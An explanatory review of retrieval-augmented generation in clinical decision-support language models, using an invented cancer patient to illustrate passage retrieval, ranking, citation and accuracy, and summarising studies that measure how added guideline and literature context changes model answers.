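# Retrieval-augmented generation and evidence dossiers in clinical language-model decision support: what added context changes and what it does not

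## What is added to the model and what it is meant to improve

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations to help them prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Older systems applied fixed rules that experts wrote from guidelines, so an inspector could read the rules and trace how a patient's data led to the advice. Many newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Developers often give the model extra text alongside the patient's case. This "added context" may be passages found by a search, sections of a clinical guideline, a prepared summary of the evidence, or the entry conditions of a clinical trial. When a search program finds the text at the time of the question, the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

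Advocates claim that added context makes answers more accurate, lets readers trace statements to their sources, and lets someone later reconstruct and check how a recommendation arose. Papers often conflate these claims, but each can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### How a language model answers a clinical question

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. From the tokens already present, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Recent models usually generate reasoning before the answer, in the same way. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit the training text. No step involves looking up a document. If a model completes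 "the usual dose of drug A is" with the right number, it does so because training made that number more probable than the alternatives. What a model can state from training alone is called its parametric knowledge.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined this knowledge to a second store outside the model, in their case Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages. A little notation shows what changes. Let x be the question, z a passage and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer. A model on its own computes

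p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given the question and the answer so far. With a passage it computes

p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the passage into one string, so the answer can change with the passage while the model's parameters stay the same. Because the parameters still affect every step, the answer also draws on knowledge stored in them, and the formula does not guarantee that the answer will follow the passage where the two conflict.

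Parametric knowledge can be missing or outdated, which matters in medicine. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about KP.3, a COVID-19 variant. A model whose training ended before the variant appeared has no information about it. A revised guideline causes a subtler problem, because the model can still answer fluently from the old edition. Even training after the revision may not help much if most of the training text still describes the old recommendation.

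Other knowledge never enters the training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) lists a hospital's own guidelines and patients' private records among the things a model cannot access. It is also hard to check what the training text did include, because the model's parameters contain no list of sources. When a clinician asks for a reference, the model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output, and the cited article may not exist. Researchers call such fabricated content hallucination.

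### One patient and four kinds of added context

Consider an invented patient, Mrs. N. She is 71 and has an advanced cancer with a genetic change, mutation M. The cancer grew during treatment with drug B. Her kidneys work poorly: they filter 40 milliliters of blood per minute, less than half the normal rate. Her oncologist wants to know what to give next. Without added context, the prompt (the text that the model receives) might read:

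> Patient: 71-year-old woman.  
> Findings: advanced cancer with mutation M; growth during treatment with drug B; kidney filtration rate 40.  
> Question: Which treatment should she receive next, and at what dose?

Researchers use prompts nearly as bare as this. The template in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) consists of the patient's age and sex, a few findings on separate lines, and a lettered list of possible diagnoses.

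Suppose the right answer for Mrs. N. is drug A at 100 milligrams a day, half the usual dose. The 2026 edition of Guideline G recommends the full 200 milligrams. A safety notice issued after that edition warned that the drug builds up in patients with weak kidneys. Each kind of added context would give the model a different part of this information.

**Retrieved passages** are short pieces of documents that a search program selects for their likely relevance to the question. The program might add:

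> Passage 1 (guideline G, 2023 edition): After drug B fails, offer drug C.  
> Passage 2 (review article, 2025): In trial T, patients lived longer with drug A than with drug C.  
> Passage 3 (safety notice, 2026): Halve the dose of drug A if the filtration rate is below 45.

Here the search returned an obsolete recommendation along with the one sentence that settles the dose. A slightly different search could have missed that sentence.

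**Guideline text** comes from a document that the developer has chosen in advance:

> Guideline G, 2026 edition, section 4.2: Adults with mutation M whose cancer grows during treatment with drug B should receive drug A, 200 milligrams daily. Strong recommendation, moderate certainty.

This is current and authoritative, and for Mrs. N. it gives the wrong dose.

**An evidence dossier** is a structured summary of the evidence on one decision, which experts or software compile beforehand and the model receives whole:

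An example evidence dossier covers treatment after drug B for a patient with mutation M. It includes the recommendation from guideline G (2026, section 4.2), which is drug A at 200 milligrams daily. The main evidence is trial T, which compared drug A with drug C. Patients with a filtration rate below 50 were not studied. The dossier also includes a later safety notice, from 2026, that halves the dose for patients with a filtration rate below 45.

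The value of a dossier depends on which fields its compilers fill in. For example, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) presents a test set that backs its scoring criteria with records of this type. They link each medical claim to the issuing organization, the year and version of the document, the exact span of source text, the target population, any threshold, and the region. They store the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, because a panel can recommend something strongly on weak evidence.

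**Trial eligibility criteria** are the conditions that a patient must meet (inclusion) or must not meet (exclusion) to enter a trial:

> Trial T. Inclusion: age 18 or over; mutation M; growth during treatment with drug B. Exclusion: kidney filtration rate below 50.

Mrs. N. meets every inclusion criterion for trial T but also meets the exclusion criterion, so she cannot join if the trial is still recruiting. If it has finished, the exclusion affects its applicability, meaning whether its result carries over to her. The exclusion means that trial T did not test drug A in patients like her, not that the drug would fail or harm her.

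In practice the four kinds overlap. A search can run over guidelines, and a dossier can include eligibility criteria. Yang and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of RAG in medicine and found that biomedical literature was the most common source, followed by clinical guidelines. The model receives all of this material as tokens in the prompt, including any "guideline" label at the head of a passage. Whether that label gives the passage extra weight has to be tested by experiment.

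### Four properties of an answer

Accuracy is agreement with the correct answer. For questions with fixed options, it is the fraction the model got right, according to the informal definition in the European Union expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). For free text, graders compare the answer with a reference. Suppose the model answers "Drug A, 100 milligrams daily" for Mrs. N., and the system keeps no record of it. This answer has only accuracy. The dose is right, but the answer departs from guideline G and cites no source, so her oncologist could not tell it from a lucky guess.

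"Drug A, 200 milligrams daily" has guideline concordance instead, meaning that it agrees with a named guideline, the 2026 edition of G, but it is wrong for her. Studies do not always distinguish guideline concordance from accuracy. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity. It took its reference answers from the guideline and gave the top accuracy score only to answers that fully agreed with it, so its accuracy score measures guideline concordance. The difference will be small for most patients, since good guidelines are usually right, but it matters for patients whom the guideline's writers did not have in mind.

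Traceability means that a reader can follow each statement to an identifiable source. For example, a model might answer, "Switch to drug C (guideline G, 2023 edition, section 4.1)." The cited section exists and recommends drug C. An oncologist can verify this in a minute and still give the wrong drug, because a newer edition has replaced the 2023 one. An answer that cited the 2026 edition, which does not contain this advice, would be worse. The reader could still find the source, but the answer would lack citation support because the cited passage neither states nor implies the claim. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that appear sourced but are incorrect or poorly supported.

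Auditability means that a third party can later reconstruct what the system received and did, and check it. Suppose the system recommends drug D for Mrs. N, and a complete log holds the prompt, the passages, the model version, the settings and the output. An investigator can replay every step, so the recommendation is auditable, even though none of the passages mentions drug D and no one on the clinical team can think of a reason for it. The investigator can also tell from the log that the fault did not lie in the documents. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, describes a record for this purpose, with the context that the software had at the moment of decision, its proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed.

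Sources define "traceability" and "auditability" differently. ALTAI defines traceability as the ability to track a data input through sampling, labeling, processing and decision making, which is closer to auditability as defined above. Vollmer and colleagues describe auditability as the traceability of a recommendation to a guideline. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026), a design proposal without a working system, separates the two ideas more clearly. It calls a system "source-verified" if each claim can be traced to a reference and "auditable" if the system logs every step from input to answer.

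*HepDecide*, a 2026 prototype for chronic liver disease, places guideline passages and patient data in a single structured prompt so that a reader can, in principle, trace each statement. Its developers also measured the quality of the generated text, but they had to withdraw those results because they had not kept the outputs or the raters' records.

### Why the same model must answer twice

Suppose that product X gives Mrs. N.'s oncologist the right dose and product Y does not, and that only product X searches the medical literature. Comparing the two products does not isolate the effect of the search, because it measures all the differences between them at once. Product X may run on a stronger model whose parametric knowledge already included the safety notice. Its developer may have instructed it to check kidney function before recommending any dose. It may also write longer answers,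 which graders tend to like.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practicing physicians to judge answers from OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, against answers from three general-purpose models, with the vendors' names hidden and each question matched to the physician's specialty. The design is sensible for a hospital choosing a tool, but it cannot isolate the effect of added context, because OpenEvidence differs from the other systems in its sources, its engineering and its tuning for physicians. Feng and colleagues interpret the comparison as a test of engineering and customization in general.

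A paired comparison removes the ambiguity. The same model answers the same questions twice, once with the added context and once without, under the same instructions and settings. If s is the score that an answer receives, the effect of the context c on question q is

s(q with c) − s(q alone),

and the average over all questions estimates the effect for that model. The difficulty of a question cancels out, since it weighs on both answers equally, and so does the general ability of the model.

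Vollmer and colleagues tried both designs. They first compared six systems, including a version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline and four other models without it. They then ran each of five base models with and without guideline text "to isolate the effect of retrieval from base-model capability". They used the same instructions and the same low temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) throughout, and repeated each question three times. They also switched off GPT-5's tools in the condition without the guideline. This matters more now that many products search the web unprompted, because the condition without the guideline is not a valid control if the model can search during it.

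Pairing leaves some problems unsolved. Graders may recognize answers that draw on added context and favor them. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from all answers before grading, but their experts could still tell the two kinds apart, and the team based its causal conclusions mainly on measures that software computed from the logs. If the added text is the same guideline the researchers used to determine the correct answers, some gain is almost inevitable, as in an open-book exam. Comparisons of traceability also favor the model with added text, because a model without supplied passages cannot cite a location in them.

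### The reasons for adding context, as hypotheses

The most common reason for adding context is to give the model current information. Lewis and colleagues noted that an operator can revise an outside store of documents directly, whereas changing what the parameters encode takes further training. If context helps for this reason, it should help most with questions whose answers changed after the model's training ended. If it helps equally with old and stable facts, the benefit probably has some other cause.

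Amugongo et al. and Yang et al. also expect fewer fabrications, because the model only has to restate a correct statement already in the prompt. A fair test has to include cases in which the supplied text is irrelevant, outdated or wrong. Passage 1 in Mrs. N.'s prompt is one such case, and without it a model might never have mentioned drug C.

The argument from local knowledge is partly true by definition, because a model cannot reproduce a hospital protocol that was in neither its training data nor its prompt. It is less obvious whether a model with the protocol in its prompt will apply it correctly to a patient with poor kidney function.

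Some developers argue that a curated collection is better than an open web search. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) gives three reasons: control over source quality, a search tuned to clinical relevance rather than similar wording, and complete traceability. These claims concern the collection and the search, so a test would keep the model the same and change only the source of the text.

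Citations are also meant to increase clinicians' trust. Alu and Oluwadare report that clinicians prefer recommendations that cite guidelines or high-quality studies, but warn that a link to a source does not make an answer correct if the source is outdated or biased. Clinicians who prefer cited recommendations also may not routinely open the citations.

In the United States, regulation gives developers another reason to show sources. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and decision support software falls outside its definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, as set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance, which is not binding, suggests that developers identify their sources, for example guidelines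 "with the date or version". It treats urgent decisions as failing this criterion, since a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. The criterion reflects a concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. The hope is that visible sources will lead clinicians to check the advice, but they could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Which of the two happens matters a good deal, because physicians in the United States already send AI tools tens of millions of clinical requests a month, according to Feng and colleagues.

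## How passages are found and selected, and where this fails

A passage can help a model only if a search program finds it, often among tens of millions of others, and places it in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process as three steps. First, a retriever searches a collection for candidate documents, and the later steps cannot recover any it misses. A reranker then sorts the candidates by relevance and keeps the best. Finally, the language model generates its answer from the question and the remaining documents.

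### Splitting documents

A whole guideline is too long to compare with a question at once, so developers first split documents into passages. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support with Adaptive Iterative Self-Query Retrieval*, Prabha, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) split their reference works on nose surgery at paragraph breaks. They split paragraphs longer than 1,000 characters again at the ends of sentences and, if necessary, at commas or semicolons, and overlapped neighboring passages by 100 characters. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from published reports of unusual patients and used overlapping passages of up to 512 tokens.

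The overlap protects a sentence that falls on a cut, but it does not help when related statements are far apart. Suppose guideline G gave the usual dose of drug A in one paragraph and the exception for weak kidneys three paragraphs later. The two would land in different passages, and a search for Mrs. N. could return the usual dose with no sign that an exception existed.

### Matching by meaning and by words

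The most common way to compare a question with a passage is to use a program called an embedding model to turn each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The model is trained to give texts that belong together vectors that point in similar directions. MedCPT, a retriever for medical literature, was trained on search logs from PubMed, the main public database of biomedical articles.

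The system computes the vectors of all passages in advance. When a question arrives, it computes one more vector and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. If the vectors had only two numbers each, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (4, 2) would have a similarity of 10 / (√5 × √20) = 1, the maximum, because they point the same way. A passage at (1, 2) would score 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8 for the same question.

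Vectors can match texts that share no words. For example, He and colleagues cite "cancer" and "neoplasm", which mean the same thing. But a text can be close to a question because it is on the same subject and still not contain the answer. A general review of drug A for mutation M may well be closer to Mrs. N.'s question than a short safety notice about kidney filtration.

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to shared words that are rare in the collection, adds less for each repetition, and lowers the scores of long passages. This works well for drug names and gene variants, where the exact string matters, but badly for synonyms. If the safety notice used only the term "renal impairment", a search for "kidney filtration rate" would miss it. BM25 appears in more than half of the keyword-based medical systems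 that He and colleagues list, often alongside vector search.

### Merging, reranking and filling the prompt

Two searches produce two rankings, and their scores do not add up sensibly, since cosine similarity stops at 1 and BM25 has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the positions:

RRF(d) = Σᵢ 1 / (60 + rankᵢ(d))

The sum runs over the searches, and a passage that is missing from a list gets nothing from it. The constant 60 is a convention that keeps a single first place from deciding the outcome. For Mrs. N. the calculation might run like this:

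| Passage | Vector search | Keyword search | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline G, 2023 edition | 1st | 8th | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| Review article, 2025 | 2nd | 3rd | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Safety notice, 2026 | 5th | 1st | 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318 |

The safety notice moves up to second place and the obsolete guideline falls to third, though the formula does not use the guideline's age.

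Other developers weight the scores by hand. Prabha and colleagues added 0.5 times the cosine similarity, 0.3 times the share of common keywords, and 0.2 times a length term, min(length, 1000) / 1000. As written, the length term favors longer passages, although they describe it as penalizing them. It rises with length up to 1,000 characters, the maximum size of their passages.

A reranker then assesses the best candidates more closely. An embedding model is fast because it processes the question and the passage separately. The usual reranker, a cross-encoder, processes them together as one text, so it can detect when a passage covers the right drug but the wrong patients. This is far too slow for millions of passages. Lee and colleagues applied it to the first 100 candidates.

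Finally, the program inserts the top k passages into the prompt. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), it numbered the passages and placed them before the question. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from these passages and to list the numbers of those it had used. A model that follows this instruction will leave out anything the search missed. The model also generates the list of numbers, so the list is not a record of what influenced the answer.

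The choice of k depends partly on how much text the model can accept. Two of the medical models that Lee and colleagues tested accept about 8,000 tokens, which fits at most three case reports of average length.

### Measuring a search

To grade a search, someone has to decide what counts as relevant. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, started from the answer. For each query they drew up "must-have statements", single facts that an adequate answer has to contain, and they counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of them, fully or in part. Their measures follow from this:

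- Precision@k is the share of the first k passages that are relevant.
- Miss@k is the share of queries for which none of the first k passages is relevant.
- Coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the first k passages supports.

In Mrs. N.'s case, the must-have statements are "give drug A" and "halve the dose because of her kidneys". Of the three passages in her prompt, the 2023 guideline supports neither statement, the review partly supports the first, and the safety notice supports the second. Precision@3 is therefore 2/3 and coverage@3 is 1. The fused ranking above puts the review and the safety notice first, so precision@2 and coverage@2 are both 1. The vector search alone put the 2023 guideline and the review first, so both measures are 1/2 and the statement about the dose is unsupported. In larger collections, a higher k usually raises coverage but lowers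 precision, because it retrieves more of the required facts along with a growing proportion of useless text.

Lee and colleagues used a simpler measure, recall@k, which records whether one particular document is among the first k results. They wrote each of their 639 questions from a single case report, then disguised the case by changing the patient's age or ethnicity, rewording terms and adding unrelated illnesses. They tested 15 retrievers on finding the original report among 53,617. Most ranked it first less than half the time, and recall approached 100% only when k was 100 to 1,000, far more reports than a prompt would normally include. The measure is a little harsh because it treats retrieving a different report with the same lesson as a failure.

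### What experts found in 200 searches

Kim and colleagues have produced the most detailed study so far of what a medical search returns. They first released it in November 2025. A December 2026 revision added tests on newer models and changed some figures, including coverage, which rose from 33% to 40.7%.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical retrieval systems so that their own would be typical. Their system used MedCPT to search PubMed, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, a collection of clinical review articles and 723,000 guideline passages, and gave the model the first 16 passages. They tested it on 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online platform and 100 practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers.

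Eighteen medical experts checked the results, making 80,482 annotations in all. Nine medical students compared each of the 1,924 must-have statements with each of the 16 passages for its query, which took 30,784 judgments, and then traced the models' references back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows graded the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

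Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the queries none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Results were better for patients' questions than for exam questions on every measure, with coverage of 53.6% against 27.8%. The exam figure is less reliable because GPT-4o picked the must-have statements out of the published explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices. For the patients' questions, physicians had marked the must-have statements.

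Kim and colleagues attribute the poor yield to the difference between how closely a passage resembles a question and how useful it is for answering it. Answering a clinical question often requires the finding that separates one diagnosis from another, and a passage about that finding may not resemble the question. In one crude failure, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Llama used some of this material in its answer.

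### Which passages the models cited

GPT-4o did not fully make up for poor search results by ignoring the irrelevant passages. The rates that Kim and colleagues report give a rough picture of an average query. About 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant, and GPT-4o cited 48.5% of those, or about 1.7. Only 41.3% of the passages it cited were relevant, so it also cited about 2.4 of the 12.5 irrelevant ones.

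GPT-4o selected passages better than chance, citing nearly half of the relevant ones and about a fifth of the irrelevant ones. Most of its citations were still to irrelevant passages because there were so many of them. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 1.0 relevant and 1.3 irrelevant passages cited per query. These averages include the nearly one-third of queries that had no relevant passages to cite; the other queries had about five relevant passages each.

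The models also lost required facts at this step. The 16 passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements, but the passages GPT-4o cited supported only 30.6%, and those Llama cited 22.1%. Some references matched no passage in the prompt, which is a general problem of citation reliability.

### What this did to the answers

With retrieval, both models did slightly worse on every measure:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
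|---|---|---|
| Answers free of factual errors | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Factual statements, as a share of all statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers containing every must-have statement in full | −2.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Correct choices on 308 exam questions | 71.1% → 70.5% | 49.4% → 45.8% |

Several of these differences are tiny. GPT-4o answered two fewer of the 308 exam questions correctly with retrieval. Its six-point drop in error-free answers was 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These results make it hard to argue that an ordinary search over good sources routinely improves answers, though they do not show that retrieval does serious harm.

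In the study, statements that cited a relevant passage were factual more often than statements that cited an irrelevant one. Llama's rates were 94.0% and 85.3%, while GPT-4o showed a smaller gap, with 97.1% against 95.2%. In one case, GPT-4o called 400 milligrams the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body absorbs the drug and had not examined safety.

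Completeness depended on whether the search had found support for the fact in question. When the search found a supporting passage and the model cited it, coverage of must-have statements rose with retrieval. Llama's coverage went up from 51.9% to 57.1%, and GPT-4o's went up from 63.7% to 66.8%. When the search found a passage but the model did not cite it, coverage fell. This comparison is partly circular, because a model that leaves out a fact would not normally cite a source for it.

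The facts for which the search found no support are better evidence, since the search comes before the answer. Among these, Llama covered 46.7% of the must-have statements without retrieval and 39.4% with it, while GPT-4o fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. Llama could evidently state some of these facts without retrieval but left them out once its prompt was full of other material. Such omissions can be hard for a clinician to notice, because an answer that leaves out a contraindication can read as smoothly as a complete one.

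### Two repairs: reformulation and filtering

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weak points. To find more of the required facts, they changed the search query. The model first answers the question without any passages, reasoning step by step, and the system then searches with that reasoning and answer instead of the original question. For Mrs. N., if the model reasoned "drug A is an option, but her kidneys are weak", the query would contain the words needed to find the safety notice.

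To filter out useless passages, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' verdicts on 3,200 pairs of query and passage, so that it labels each passage "yes" or "no". The final system discards the passages labeled "no" and gives the rest to the answering model.

They tested the combination on 2,374 items from five medical question sets and 1,278 case puzzles published in the *JAMA* journals, none of which had been used to design it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

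| Model | Question sets, ordinary retrieval | Question sets, with repairs | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repairs beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models that Kim and colleagues ran on the question sets. Each repair helped by itself, and the two together worked best overall. But the benefit over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, there was no benefit, and the repairs recovered only part of the performance lost with ordinary retrieval.

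They also tested the system on 2,019 hospital dermatology records, using only Llama models because the data could not leave the institution. The share of cases in which the 8B model's first guess was a documented diagnosis was 8.2 percentage points higher with ordinary retrieval than with none, and 10.5 points higher with the repaired version. But in the 40 cases that dermatologists reviewed, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used no retrieval, ordinary retrieval or the repaired version.

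Neither repair came close to fixing the search. In 27 *JAMA* cases that experts annotated as before, coverage in the first eight passages rose from 33.6% to 41.1%, but the number of cases without a single relevant passage went from five to six. More than a third of the passages that the model cited were still irrelevant. Reformulation can also mislead the search when the model's first guess is wrong. For one child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus, so the search returned material on parvovirus and nothing on ehrlichiosis.

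Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong model does not benefit from retrieval because it already contains most of what textbooks and PubMed offer on established medicine, so the passages add little and can still mislead. Their questions rarely depended on a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol, which are the cases that motivate retrieval. The results of Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. On their rare cases, GPT-5.2 was right 56% of the time alone and up to about 82% with retrieval. However, their collection always contained the report each question came from, which is not guaranteed in a real clinic.

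The detailed annotations therefore cover two models from 2024, and the newer models have only accuracy scores. No one has yet checked passage by passage whether GPT-5.4 or its successors cite irrelevant text as often as GPT-4o did.

### Structured questions and repeated searches

Another way to improve the query is to give it a fixed form. Clinicians learn to break a question into population, intervention, comparison, outcome and time, abbreviated PICOT. For Mrs. N., the population might be a 71-year-old with mutation M, cancer that grew on drug B and a kidney filtration rate of 40. The intervention would be drug A, the comparison drug C, the outcomes survival and side effects, and the time the next line of treatment. The query then includes the kidney finding even if the oncologist's question did not mention it.

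Prabha and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro fill in these fields. If too many stayed empty, it switched to SPICE, a looser scheme that begins with the setting. In the full version of their system, the model also reviewed each answer, flagged unsupported or vague statements, rewrote the query and searched again, for up to ten rounds. The system kept the answer with the highest confidence score, which measured how closely the answer matched the query and the passages.

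One study tested four versions on 30 questions from patients recovering from nose surgery. Recall here means the share of all relevant items that the system found.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Fully accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.17 | 0.40 | 4 of 30 |
| PICOT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 9 of 30 |
| SPICE | 0.46 | 0.75 | 12 of 30 |
| PICOT or SPICE, with repeated search | 0.53 | 1.00 | 16 of 30 |

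The steady improvement is encouraging, but the reported 87% accuracy includes answers that mixed correct and incorrect information. Only 53% were fully accurate. The collection held only authoritative texts on the one operation, so perfect recall here is weak evidence of how well a search through all of PubMed would work. The test also did not include the model without retrieval, so it cannot show whether even the best system did better than the model alone.

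One of their examples shows how the repeated search improves results. A patient asked what to apply to the incision, and the best-scoring rewrite asked whether to use an ointment, keep the incision dry or do something else that the surgeon had prescribed. The rewrite listed some possible answers, much like the reformulation Kim and colleagues used, and the method presumably has the same weakness when the list omits the right answer.

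Some recent systems let the model run the whole search. It decides what to look for, reads the results and searches again until it stops. Developers call the more elaborate versions "deep research" models. Lee and colleagues gave two of them the same collection of case reports. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and DR Tulu 19.9%, both far below the 82% that GPT-5.2 reached with a single conventional search. However, the systems differed in model as well as search method. The scoring may also have worked against the deep research systems, which tend to write long reports weighing many options, because the grader rejected answers that mentioned the right procedure without making it the main recommendation. The result is early and covers only two systems, and Kim and colleagues tested only single-pass searches. Still, Lee and colleagues' result does not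 support the assumption that more rounds of searching must produce better answers.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models without search, giving each one the exact report that contained the answer. The models still made many errors. In more than 40% of the remaining errors from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model may have understood the report but answered a different question from the one asked. It typically bundled several treatments or added later steps when the question asked for a single next step.

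## How accuracy changes when guidelines and literature are added

Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary search of general medical sources barely improved most models' accuracy and slightly reduced that of the strongest ones. Other researchers have seen accuracy rise by 20 points or more after supplying a clinical guideline. Both results are possible because added context can correct some answers and make others wrong, and the net effect depends on the model, the questions and the text.

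### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Suppose a model on its own answers a share a of the questions correctly. Added context corrects a share g of its errors and spoils a share h of its correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)g − ah.

In this illustration, added context corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (g = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (h = 0.05). A model that starts at 60% accuracy gives 40 wrong answers in every 100. The context corrects 12 of them and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, a net gain of 9 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% gives 10 wrong answers. The context corrects 3 of them but spoils 4.5 of the 90 right ones on average, a net loss of 1.5 points. The two effects cancel when the starting accuracy a equals g / (g + h), which is about 86% here.

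If g and h stayed fixed, stronger models would gain less and less from added context and eventually become less accurate with it. But both can change. A stronger model may be better at ignoring a misleading passage, which lowers h. Its remaining errors may be judgment calls that no passage can resolve, which lowers g. However, some errors come from facts missing from the model's training data, such as the 2026 safety notice about Mrs. N.'s drug, and a passage can correct those however strong the model is. A better search should raise g and lower h because it gives the model more useful passages and fewer wrong ones.

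Most studies report only total accuracy, which hides how many answers retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o answered two fewer of 308 exam questions correctly with retrieval. The passages may have made two answers wrong and corrected none, or made 32 wrong and corrected 30. A hospital would want to know which, because in the second case the passages changed the outcome of one question in five.

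The totals do set a lower limit on g. If accuracy rises from a to b, the context must have corrected at least (b − a) / (1 − a) of the original errors. The true share is higher if the context also made some correct answers wrong.

### The same models with and without a German guideline

Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity. In their first comparison, six systems answered each question three times, and three specialists rated the 900 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline averaged 3.80. ConsensusGPT, which adds scientific literature to GPT-5, averaged 3.50. The four models with no added text averaged between 2.54 and 2.86.

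In the paired test, which isolates the effect of the guideline, each of five models received the five passages that a search had ranked highest. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers without being told which condition each came from. The last column below shows each gain divided by the largest gain possible on the five-point scale.

| Model | Without guideline | With guideline | Gain | Share of possible gain |
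|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 | 37% |

The weaker models gained more, even relative to their room for improvement. The gains of DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough that chance could explain them. The pattern did not fully hold on 25 further questions about the same guideline, where DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, the same as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. How much a strong model benefits seems to depend at least as much on the questions as on the model.

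These gains probably arose because the questions asked for details that a model rarely memorizes. Of the 50 questions, 22 tested recall of specific guideline content and 17 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something or how good the evidence is. Only five described a patient. A model can correctly name the standard treatment for a tumor and still get wrong the grade a German panel gave it. New information does not explain the gains, because the guideline dates from March 2021, well before these models were trained. The result is encouraging for quick guideline lookup, but it is weaker evidence about decisions such as Mrs. N.'s, where the oncologist has to notice that the guideline does not fit.

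Retrieval had a larger and more even effect on hallucination. Claude flagged fabricated or contradicted claims in 42% of the answers without the guideline and 4% of those with it. The rate fell from 28% to 4% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 2% for DeepSeek, so strong models benefited too. The measure is broad, though, because it also covers any claim that contradicts the reference answer, which came from the guideline. In the first comparison, human reviewers had flagged far fewer answers, from 1.3% to 11.3% depending on the system. They flagged 7.3% of the answers from the system with the guideline, more than for three of the four models without it. Vollmer and colleagues consider the later figures better, but the difference shows that a hallucination rate depends heavily on the reviewer and the definition used.

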